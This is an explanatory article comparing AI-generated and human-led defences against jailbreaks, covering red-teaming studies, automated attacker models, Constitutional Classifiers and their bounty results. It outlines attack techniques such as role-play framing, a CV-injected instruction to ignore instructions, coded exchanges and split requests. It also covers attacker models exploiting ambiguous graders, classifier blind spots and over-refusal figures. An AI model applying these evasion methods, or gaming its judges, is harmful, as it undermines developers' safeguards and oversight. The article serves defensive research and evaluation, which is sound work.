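# AI-versus-AI defences against jailbreaks, and whether they scale better than human-led safety training

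## What is a jailbreak, and how have people trained models to resist one?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, will write about nearly anything unless their developers train them not to. Developers therefore train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with making weapons, and often add filters. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or filtered it to refuse. For some years, defending against jailbreaks was mostly manual work. People attacked the model and graded its responses, and the developer retrained it on the results. Developers now use other AI models for much of this work, including writing thousands of attacks and the data that trains the defence. Whether these defences scale better than the older ones is disputed.

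In a harmless example of a jailbreak, a chatbot trained not to insult people refuses when a user asks for an insult, but complies when the user asks it to play a rude comedian in a sketch. The user wanted the same thing both times and changed only how they asked for it. A universal jailbreak works, with small changes, across many forbidden requests, so an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each request.

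### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections, a mistake Willison (2024) addresses in "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One applicant hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. The recruiter is the user here and has done nothing wrong, and the applicant never had access to the system.

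*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that the attacker is usually the user in a jailbreak, but an outsider in this sort of injection. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) distinguish the two differently in *SoK*, a survey of injection attacks. They define a jailbreak by its goal, which is to get content that the model's safety training forbids, and an injection by its method, which is to override trusted instructions with untrusted text. Under these definitions, the two categories overlap, but neither contains the other.

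A defence's results against jailbreaks are weak evidence of how well it would stop prompt injection, and vice versa. A jailbreak defence can look for dangerous content, but a filter that catches every question about weapons would still pass a CV containing the instruction "Approve this candidate". A recruiter might type that sentence every day, and it is a problem here only because it came from the CV. Conversely, a model that ignores all instructions in web pages may still comply with a harmful request that its own user frames as role-play. Researchers also tend to test the two separately. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak defence, leaves injection through tools and outside documents out of its tests, and Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested no systems that use tools.

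### Why safety training leaves gaps

Safety training works on examples. The developer shows the model a set of inputs and adjusts it until its behaviour on them is acceptable. The hope is that the behaviour carries over to other inputs, but nothing in the procedure guarantees this, and there are a great many other inputs. Damianakis and Psounis give the arithmetic. A model reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and a typical vocabulary has about 100,000 of them, so the number of possible inputs just 50 tokens long is

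$$(10^5)^{50} = 10^{250}.$$

No team of people or machines can search that many strings, but most of them are gibberish, so the figure overstates the practical problem. Damianakis and Psounis expect working attacks to fall into a fairly small number of families, each manipulating the model in its own way. They also expect wide gaps between the families, which a search that makes small changes to known attacks will rarely cross. If they're right, covering the attack space is more feasible than searching every string, but ten thousand variations on one attack may cover very little of it.

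*Jailbroken* (2023) gave the general problem its usual name, "mismatched generalization". A model's abilities come from far broader training than its refusals do, so it can understand some inputs that its safety training never covered. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) provides some direct evidence that the choice of safety examples matters. The experimenters kept the training run fixed, swapped one set of safety data for another, and compared which of 3,212 harmful prompts broke the resulting models. The swap changed the set of successful prompts more than a fresh training run on the same data did. Nearly all of the difference came from prompts in one collection, WildJailbreak, and the swap had apparently removed training examples from that same collection. On jailbreaks written by humans, the pattern reversed slightly. The test was small, with three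 base models and two sets of safety data, but its results fit the simple explanation that models best resist jailbreaks similar to their training examples.

### Where a defence can sit

Developers can defend against jailbreaks by training the model itself, by adding a safeguard classifier (a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous ones), or by monitoring traffic, with staff and software looking for suspicious use and acting on it. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's account of its tests for biological risks, describes all three. Changes in training reduced harmful outputs, and classifier filters made it harder to collect the many pieces of expert knowledge needed to do harm. Monitoring and enforcement tools ran on the public product but not on the version the testers used.

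A classifier has the same problem of gaps, since it too learns from examples. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that training classifiers on more varied safety data helped with some unfamiliar kinds of failure, but did nothing for others or made them worse. Monitoring helps in a different way, because an attacker usually needs many tries to get an attack right, and the failed ones leave evidence. David C makes this point about injection, and it seems just as true of jailbreaks.

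Here, "defender model" means the system a developer trains to withstand attacks, whether that is the model itself or a classifier guarding it. Adversarial training means training the defender model on attacks against it so that it resists them.

### The human-led loop

Human-led safety training is safety training in which people write most of the attacks, model answers and labels. In outline it goes like this:

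1. Testers attack the model. This is red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its failures before others do.
2. Labellers read the replies and grade them, or pick the worse of two.
3. Writers supply the answers that the model should have given.
4. The developer retrains the model on all this, and the testers start again on the new version.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, described an early run of the loop at Anthropic. They hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In each attack, a worker chatted with a model, typically for one to four turns, and tried to get it to produce something harmful. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end the worker rated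 the attack from 0 to 4.

The team then used the picks to train a preference model, a second model that scores replies for harmlessness. The team used the scores in two ways. In rejection sampling, the system generated 16 replies and showed only the two that scored as least harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the team adjusted the model itself so that its replies would score higher. The third step of the loop is missing here because the model produced all the replies and people only chose among them. In other versions of RLHF, according to *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026), developers also train on human demonstrations of good behaviour.

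The main finding was that RLHF models got harder to attack as they grew. Plain models, models with only a prompt asking for good behaviour, and rejection-sampling models showed no trend with size. The result is only partly good news for human-led training, because the trend appears in the preference model's scores, which RLHF trains a model to raise. In the workers' own ratings, Ganguli and colleagues found no clear trend with size for any type. The rejection-sampling models were the hardest to break overall, and the team suspected this was because those models dodged questions.

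Relying on people to write and rate attacks also caused problems. About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 of the workers, and some workers filled their quotas by reusing one template. When three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised agreement to 0.49.

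Ganguli and colleagues called manual attacking "expensive (and possibly slow)" at scale, though the wages look modest. Most workers got between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At that rate, wages for the whole set would total roughly $60,000 to $75,000, although a few workers were paid by the hour. Expertise is harder to find. The team couldn't tell whether its crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to judge an answer about weapons or drugs, and Anthropic's biological tests a year later took more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts. Human testing has since spread to several languages and to public events, as Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes, and also to bug bounties and competitions.

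### Counting successes

The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or test scenarios in which the attack works. The two shares can differ widely. If a tester tries each of 100 forbidden requests ten times and succeeds in 40 of the 1,000 attempts, the success rate is 4% of attempts but could be as high as 40% of requests.

| How the 40 successes fall | Rate per attempt | Rate per scenario |
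|---|---|---|
| 4 requests succeed on all ten tries | 4% | 4% |
| 20 requests succeed on two tries each | 4% | 20% |
| 40 requests succeed on one try each | 4% | 40% |

More tries raise the rate per scenario further. If each try has an independent chance $p$ of working, the chance that at least one of $K$ tries works is $1-(1-p)^K$. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack method got 392 tries per request and had a reported success rate of 89%, while its rival got one try and had a rate of 31%. With 392 tries, a request that works only 1% of the time succeeds at least once with probability 0.98, so the comparison shows very little about which method is better. An attacker who can retry freely cares about the rate per scenario, but the rate per attempt also matters when monitoring shuts an account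 after a few failures.

Measuring an attack's success rate also requires a judge, either a person or a model, to decide which attempts succeeded. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated judges the same replies. For 520 replies from one model, one judge found a success rate of 1.9% and another found 7.7%, while the human labels gave 5.0%. Those two judges also disagreed about which of two models was more vulnerable to attack, though the human labels showed hardly any difference between the models. Small differences between published success rates probably deserve little trust unless the judge is the same, and even then a judge may make more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's.

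A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing everything. As Maple and colleagues put it, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe." Evaluations of a defence should therefore report over-refusal, meaning how often it refuses or blocks legitimate requests, alongside the attack success rate. In their benchmark of eight openly available models, known jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without one. These models may be robust. They may also have failed to understand the disguised requests, or have refused requests because they looked like jailbreaks, regardless of what they asked for. In that last case, they would also turn away harmless users who write in an odd style. *aiXamine* (2026), another benchmark, attributes both over-refusal and weakness to new attacks to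 models memorising familiar patterns of risk without grasping what makes them risky. Its evidence is that scores vary widely between related tests, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Four jobs, and who does them

The loop contains four jobs that a developer can assign separately.

| Job | If people do it | If a model does it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Policy staff decide what the model should refuse | A model drafts detailed rules from a short brief |
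| Making attacks | Crowdworkers or experts try to break the model | An attacker model, prompted or trained for the purpose, looks for inputs that make another model fail |
| Writing good answers | Writers compose the reply that the model should have given | A model writes or revises the reply |
| Judging | Labellers grade the replies | A classifier or a second language model grades them |

An AI-versus-AI defence is built largely from attacks, answers or labels that AI models generate. Human-led training is at the other end of the range, and most real projects fall somewhere between. Ganguli and colleagues' project counts as human-led because human workers made the attacks, but a model produced all the replies, and another model, trained on the workers' choices, did much of the judging. The team deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let each worker decide what it meant.

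Some of the jobs have moved from people to models more than others. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used a classifier as judge, 35 used a language model and only 13 used human annotators (some used more than one). People and models often share the work of making attacks. In the practice that Anthropic described in 2024, experts worked out a threat by hand, and a model then produced hundreds or thousands of variations on their inputs. The company had also begun to use one model to generate attacks and to train another on the results, in repeated rounds. At Anthropic, the job of setting the rules has moved least. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a team of human specialists who design the policy on what Claude may be used for. Self-play is the most automated approach, in which attacker and defender train together and each earns its reward at the other's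 expense.

The more of these jobs a model does, the more the defence depends on which attacks that model can generate and recognise. A blind spot is a class of attack that the generating model does not produce or the judge does not recognise. Developers usually look for blind spots by testing with held-out attacks, which they keep out of training. People have blind spots too. Ganguli and colleagues found no requests for a malicious program among the nearly 39,000 attacks in their study, although the models had been trained partly on computer code. The crowdworkers also missed some role-play attacks that the researchers had found by trying the models themselves.

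## Why might AI-led defence scale faster than human-led defence?

The case for AI-led defence starts with the limits of human testing. OpenAI described these in July 2026, when it announced GPT-Red, an attacker model that it had trained through self-play. Human red teaming alone is "difficult to scale", according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), because each exercise takes a long time to design and run, which delays the discovery of flaws. The exercises also "cannot generate the volume and diversity of adversarial data needed" for training. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in the accompanying paper, *GPT-Red*, that a model trained on a few attacks soon overfits, which means that it learns those particular patterns and stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. OpenAI hopes for a "flywheel", in which today's models attack tomorrow's and make them more robust, and the more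 robust models then provide better practice for the next attacker.

OpenAI was mostly writing about prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, so applying the argument to jailbreaks is partly extrapolation.

Fabian (2026), Google's head of red teams, came to a similar view by looking at attackers. *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* discusses break-ins to company networks, where the number of skilled people used to limit how many attacks a group could run. AI agents loosen that limit, so Fabian advises a red team to "build its own Red Teaming agent" that copies the tools attackers are developing. He thinks defenders can build such an agent before attackers do: "Every capability available to the attacker is available to you first".

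OpenAI says it will keep using human testers alongside GPT-Red, and Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes OpenAI and Google DeepMind combining automated tests with human ones in November 2026. The balance is shifting towards automation, though. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had met its internal red-teaming goal ahead of a January 2027 target and had built an automated system in doing so.

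### Four meanings of "scale"

In the simplest sense, scaling a defence means generating more attacks to test it against. A developer can start a thousand copies of an attacker model much faster than it can hire a thousand experts. But more attempts aren't worth much by themselves. In 2024, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reported that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work.

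"Scale" can also mean a lower cost per flaw found. This is closer to what a developer wants, but it requires a way to compare the severity of flaws, because jailbreaks differ greatly in how much harm they allow. Anthropic published only an early draft of a severity scale when it redeployed its model Claude Fable 5. Without an agreed severity scale, a system that finds twenty trivial flaws can look more cost-effective than a tester who finds one universal jailbreak.

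A third meaning of "faster" is quicker testing before a release. Anthropic announced an automated red-teaming system called Anvil in November 2026. It cut some searches from weeks to hours, according to a Chinese press report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). A developer with two weeks between finishing a model and launching it can't complete a seven-week search, but may have time for several rounds of a search that takes hours, fixing flaws between rounds.

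Lastly, an AI-led defence can improve as models grow more capable. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring method at Anthropic in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation just after replying. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the model that held the conversation also rates it, Zhang and colleagues expect that the quality of the ratings "improves as our models do". Human testers don't automatically improve when a new model is released, although they can use it as a tool.

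A developer could run more attacks, pay less for each flaw it finds and get results sooner without making its model any harder to break. The full argument therefore has to cover how the attacks would improve the defence.

### The argument in five premises

1. Models produce attacks more cheaply and quickly than people do. In one of Anthropic's tests, 智东西 reports, Anvil sent 435 requests before it found its first substantial leak of a model's reasoning, while human experts needed about 102,200. Requests aren't the whole bill, though. The premise would be false if each confirmed flaw cost as much as one found by hand, once the developer had paid for computing, engineers and people to check the results.

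2. The attacks are numerous and varied enough to train on. In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues often saw an attacker settle on a narrow class of strategies when it faced a single defender. They got more variety by using many defenders with different weaknesses. To refute this premise, a critic could group the attacks by how they work and show that the number of groups stops growing as attacks pile up, while people keep finding new kinds.

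3. Attacker models improve with compute and capability. OpenAI's 2024 research found that more capable models helped with thinking up goals for an attack, judging whether it had worked and telling different attacks apart. Wallace and colleagues add a reason to expect the supply of practice to grow. They convert ordinary training tasks into scenarios for attack, so each new kind of work that a developer teaches its models can also become a place to attack them. The evidence against this premise would be a flat curve: a newer attacker, or the same one with ten times the compute, finds no more flaws in the same defender. The defender has to stay fixed, because otherwise a low success rate might only mean that the defence had improved.

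4. Training on these attacks makes the defender robust. This is false if the attacker returns with fresh attacks and breaks the retrained model as often as before. It is also false if the model resists only by refusing more of everything.

5. The robustness holds against attackers outside the loop, meaning people and models that had no part in the training. Evidence on this is harder to read, because every defence fails sometimes. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype safeguard that withstood thousands of hours of human attempts at a universal jailbreak, though it also refused many legitimate requests. Government testers later found vulnerabilities in versions of these classifiers, both before and after deployment, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Neither result settles the matter. It would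 count heavily against the premise if outsiders broke a defence as easily after the AI-generated training as before it.

The argument can fail in part. If only the fifth premise is false, the developer has still found real flaws cheaply and fixed them, but its model mainly resists one attacker.

### A month of testing, with assumed costs

Suppose a developer spends a month testing a model with each method. The figures in the table are all assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and only the human rate of one distinct flaw per 100 hours has some basis in a real exercise. 智东西 reports that testers in a bug bounty on Anthropic's biosecurity classifier spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks, and found a severe jailbreak for one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three more. That is about 108 hours for each question they broke.

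| All figures assumed | Human testing | Automated testing |
|---|---|---|
| Making attacks | 10 testers for 160 hours each, at $100 an hour: $160,000 | 400,000 attempts at $0.15 each: $60,000 |
| Running the system | None | 2 engineers for a month: $40,000 |
| Checking results | Included in the testers' hours | 4,000 flagged attempts at 6 minutes each, at $100 an hour: $40,000 |
| Total cost | $160,000 | $140,000 |
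| Attempts | 16,000 | 400,000 |
| Distinct flaws found | 16 | 40 |
| Cost per attempt | $10 | $0.35 |
| Cost per distinct flaw | $10,000 | $3,500 |

Automated attempts are about 29 times cheaper than human ones here, but finding each distinct flaw is only about three times cheaper with automation, because most of the successful automated attempts repeat one another. The cost advantage depends on how varied the attacks are. If the 4,000 flagged attempts had contained 10 distinct flaws instead of 40, each flaw would have cost $14,000 to find, which is more than it cost with human testers.

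The table also assumes that the developer can use an existing model as its attacker. GPT-Red needed its own training run, which used about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. If training an attacker cost $2.6 million (again an assumption), the saving of $6,500 per flaw would cover that cost after 400 flaws. At 40 flaws a month, that would take ten months, by which time the developer may want a newer attacker.

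Even with perfect figures, the comparison would leave the fifth premise untested. Suppose that outside attackers would eventually have used 12 of the 16 flaws that people found, but only 8 of the 40 that the machine found, because the rest relied on strange text that nobody else would write. The cost per flaw that outsiders would have used would then be about $13,300 for the human testers and $17,500 for the machine. If outsiders would have used 30 of the machine's flaws, its cost would fall to about $4,700 per flaw. The developer can't tell which case is true by counting its own findings. It can test the fourth premise in-house by retraining the model and running the attacker again, but to test the fifth it needs attackers who took no part in the training.

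### Three replies

Models can write attacks by the hundred thousand, but sceptics can answer that a bigger sample from one attacker model may just contain more of the kinds of attack it already tends to write. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, calls it "extremely persistent about drilling down into an attack that it has discovered". This helps when a developer wants every variation on a known attack, but not with attacks that the model never produces. The same article reports that GPT-Red does poorly at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers manage easily. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that people may find whole classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't try.

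Some failures are hard for a machine to notice. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (2026) examines prompts for image generators that look harmless but lead to unsafe or biased pictures, especially for users from under-represented communities. It argues that automated methods lack the understanding of language and culture needed to catch these prompts, so its method starts from prompts written by people. A large number of findings can also mislead the developer. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* warns that a dashboard with 232 critical findings "is easy to mistake for security".

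Another reply is that people still write the rules and check the judge, so automation moves the human bottleneck without removing it. In the example above, staff account for $80,000 of the $140,000, so free computing would lower the cost per flaw from $3,500 to $2,000. Ten times as many attempts would produce 40,000 flagged results, which would take 4,000 hours to check at six minutes each. The developer can skip most of that work if it trusts the automated judge, but it needs people to find out whether the judge is reliable. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic recommends validating AI graders against human experts.

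The worry about judges is practical because training rewards an attacker for whatever the judge counts as a success. In a harmless example from Wallace and colleagues, the developer told a model not to use emojis or symbols, and the attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, which the automatic checker counted as a violation. They call such ambiguous cases "common tricks that our attacker models exploit", and they use a mix of programs and language models to throw out invalid attacks, though someone still has to decide what counts as invalid.

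In specialist fields, that person has to be an expert, and Anthropic warned in 2023 that the knowledge involved was likely to be sensitive. Outside testers can also increase public trust and the legitimacy of risk assessments, two benefits of external red teaming listed in *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). More attacks from a developer's own model would do little for either.

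The remaining objection is that attackers can use the same models. If automation makes attacks ten times cheaper for the developer, it may do the same for everyone else. AI-led defence could then outpace human-led defence and still fall further behind attackers. Attackers also have the easier task, because they need only one working jailbreak while the developer has to prevent them all. Keeping the best models private may not help for long. In August 2026, Fabian expected open-weight models to match the cybersecurity abilities of that month's leading models within 6 to 12 months. Anyone can download and modify open-weight models, so malicious users can remove their safeguards.

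OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, and one of its creators, Chris Choquette-Choo, told MIT Technology Review that training such an attacker is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do". But outsiders may not need to copy it to find similar attacks. OpenAI presented one of GPT-Red's attacks as new, and after the article appeared, independent researchers said they had devised a very similar one at around the same time, as part of a winning hackathon entry.

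## How does a model write the training data for a defence?

Most of the method comes from two 2022 papers. One used a model to write attacks, and the other used a model to write better answers and judge them.

### Models that attack and models that correct themselves

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, set a language model to attack a chatbot. Both ran on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker wrote a question, the chatbot replied, and a smaller classifier decided whether the reply was offensive. The team tried four ways of producing questions:

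1. They gave the attacker the start of a numbered list, "List of questions to ask someone", and let it carry on. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a success rate of 3.7% of attempts.
2. They put five of these questions into the prompt, favouring ones that had worked, so that the attacker would write more like them.
3. They retrained the attacker on the questions that had worked.
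4. They used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the attacker for offensive replies and penalised it for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

With the weakest penalty, reinforcement learning raised the attacker's success rate above 40%, but 78% of its questions then contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as effective and as varied as a set written by paid human attackers. However, variety was measured by how few words and phrases the questions shared, so ten differently worded versions of one trick would still have counted as varied.

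The human questions were also more often offensive in themselves, at about 36%, against 2.3% for the first method and at most 19% for reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues concluded that testing by people and testing by models complement each other. They weren't really studying jailbreaks, since the chatbot relied on a written prompt for its good behaviour and had no training to refuse. They also suggested repairs, such as deleting bad examples from the chatbot's training data, but didn't carry them out.

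Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a model write good answers and judge harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would go along with many harmful requests. In one example, a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model agreed. The team told the model to criticise its answer under a written principle, and it noted that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They then told it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against the idea.

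The model rewrote its answer to each of 182,831 prompts four times, each time following a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the prompts in attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected, and a model wrote the other 140,335. Bai and colleagues then trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers. The criticisms that the model wrote before rewriting were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did nearly as well when they skipped that step.

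The second stage resembled RLHF, but with AI labels for harm. The newly trained model wrote two replies to each prompt, and another model picked the less harmful one according to a randomly chosen principle. People still judged which reply was more helpful, in 135,296 comparisons.

Crowdworkers who chatted with the finished models judged them less harmful than models trained on human harm labels. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because these workers had instructions to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, while the workers who produced the older human labels had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion. Part of the gap may come from better instructions rather than from the switch to AI labels. Models trained too long on the AI labels also began adding stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies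 to hostile prompts.

### Following one rule through the process

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers combine these ideas in a separate safeguard. A model uses written rules to generate thousands of prompts and answers, which serve as training data for two classifiers. Anthropic chose classifiers partly because, in early experiments, training a model on successful attacks didn't reliably carry over to new settings, such as from text to code.

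People begin by writing two lists of rules, one for forbidden content and one for permitted content. In the version for chemical weapons, the permitted list includes "Discussing the chemistry of cooking and baking". It also includes rules that seem unrelated to weapons, such as one for making a sandwich. Some permitted rules cover other crimes, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is meant to block only content about chemical weapons.

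Next, a model writes prompts for each rule. For the baking rule, a prompt might be "Why does bread brown in the oven?" (Anthropic hasn't published the real prompts). The model then writes an answer, explaining that heat makes sugars and proteins in the dough react. Anthropic uses a helpful-only model, one not trained to refuse, because an ordinary model would decline to write the forbidden examples. Another model removes any refusals. Nobody has to read and label the bread example, because it came from a permitted rule.

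The system then makes variations of the bread question. It can translate the question into French, reword it, put different background instructions in front of it, write it in the style of a known jailbreak, or combine several of these changes. The question remains harmless throughout, so the classifier gets examples of harmless content in an odd style. Anthropic deliberately makes one exception, which is that the classifiers block attempts to set up a coded exchange whatever the subject, even if a user invents a cipher only to discuss bread.

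The prototype also trained on attacks from an attacker model, which Anthropic had prompted with descriptions of known jailbreaks. The updated version left these attacks out because, in early experiments, the supposedly harmless examples were too similar to forbidden content and made the training data noisy. The updated version, which had the better published results, relied on generated examples and variations without a separate attacker model.

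The training data needs harmless examples as well as harmful ones. Anthropic includes a pool of harmless text collected by contractors, and found that adding data generated from its rules for permitted content improved robustness by over 40%. If the classifier can reliably tell questions about baking from questions about weapons, the developer can set a stricter threshold for blocking without blocking more harmless questions. Removing any one of three groups of rules for permitted content (harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and crimes outside chemistry) also made the classifiers worse.

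Two classifiers then train on the data. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and decides whether to block it. The output classifier has a harder task, because users see a reply while the model is still writing it. After every token, it has to estimate whether the complete reply will be harmful. Let $y$ be 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let $p_t$ be the estimated probability of harm after $t$ tokens. For a reply of $T$ tokens, training tries to minimise

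$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[y\log p_t+(1-y)\log(1-p_t)\right]+\lambda L_{\text{next}}.$$

The final term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the classifier good at predicting ordinary text, which helps prevent overfitting. For the answer about bread, $y=0$, so each token adds $-\log(1-p_t)$ to the total. An estimate of 0.01 adds about 0.01, while an estimate of 0.9 adds about 2.3. During training, Anthropic gradually replaces $p_t$ with the highest estimate so far in the reply, because in real use a single estimate above the threshold ends the reply. If the words "baking soda" trigger a high estimate, that mistake then adds to the total at every later token.

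In the last step, Anthropic chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms on collections of ordinary prompts below fixed limits. If a classifier keeps blocking some kind of harmless question, people can add a rule that permits it and generate more data. Early experiments suggested that this reduces false alarms.

### Testing the first version

Before Anthropic had a version fit for everyday use, it invited 405 people to test a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Over two months, 183 of them took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that they spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so it usually says "more than 3,000".

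No submission got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. When the answers had to be about as detailed as an unguarded model's, the most successful participant got six across all their submissions. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The test therefore showed that a very strict filter could hold up against skilled people, but it didn't test a filter that refused few enough requests to be usable.

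The updated version had more rules about what is permitted, more training data and more variations. Anthropic tested the model on 10,000 machine-made jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, with and without the classifiers. The classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

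The system refuses chemistry questions more often than average. The guarded model on its own refused 3.6% of chemistry questions from real chatbot users, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On a set of graduate-level chemistry questions, the classifiers had a false-positive rate of 26%. Larger classifiers produced fewer false positives at the same level of robustness, so Anthropic expects the problem to shrink.

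The fall from 86% to 4.4% is impressive, and the team tested the classifiers on 5,681 held-out prompts that used techniques missing from the training variations, some of them entirely new. But the same team assembled both the training variations and the test, and it used its jailbreak dataset to choose the thresholds, which may have made the 4.4% figure too low. No single technique in the automated test got answers to all ten questions, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the classifiers would also stop universal jailbreaks.

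Anthropic tested that idea in February 2025 by putting a guarded model online for a week and inviting anyone to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got at least one answer spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

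Participants had two advantages over real attackers. They could see immediately from an automated grader whether an answer had enough detail, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have watched for repeated attempts and fixed weaknesses. Both advantages probably helped participants find the jailbreak sooner, but it was real, and nothing in the automated test results had suggested it existed.

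### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic published a new version, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026 and presented it at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the company made the change partly to reduce the old version's extra computing and refusals.

The other security-related reason was that further testing had uncovered two kinds of attack that the old design handled badly. Attackers could spread a request across harmless-looking text, or they could elicit a reply that made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt. The old output classifier saw only the reply, so it could miss what such a reply meant however well it was trained. Government testers had also found a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching that one attack.

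Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together. The training data came from the same process as before, and the team could use its standard input classifier for the new job without special training. The improvement came from giving the classifier more of the conversation, and extra synthetic data would not have produced the same improvement.

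The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old system, so the team looked for ways to reduce this. It first tried having a small classifier check every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that checks the numbers a model computes as it writes for signs of harm. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores.

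Anthropic paid people to try to make each system answer eight forbidden questions. It counted a "high-risk" flaw when an attack got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk flaws found | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100 | 0.073% |
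| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the old system. It refused 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic compares this with the 0.38% it reported in 2025, but its rebuilt version of the old system, shown in the table, is a fairer baseline and refused only 0.073%. Against that baseline, the final version's main gain is in compute, and two of the designs that use more compute refused slightly less.

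The evidence on robustness is weaker. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours of work. That is the lowest rate in the table, but all the rates rest on small counts. If the old and final systems were equally vulnerable, and the 14 flaws found in them fell at random across their 893,000 queries, the final version would still have one flaw or none about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between tests, so the attackers didn't face quite the same task.

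According to the paper's summary, "no attack on this system successfully elicited responses to all eight target queries" with answers "comparable in detail to an undefended model". The results section makes the stronger claim that no universal jailbreak answered all eight questions with even half that detail. Both claims cover only this system and this round of testing, and both would hold even if an attack had answered seven of the questions. Anthropic also made the weaker claim about the two-stage system, but added in a footnote that experts outside the bounty had found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

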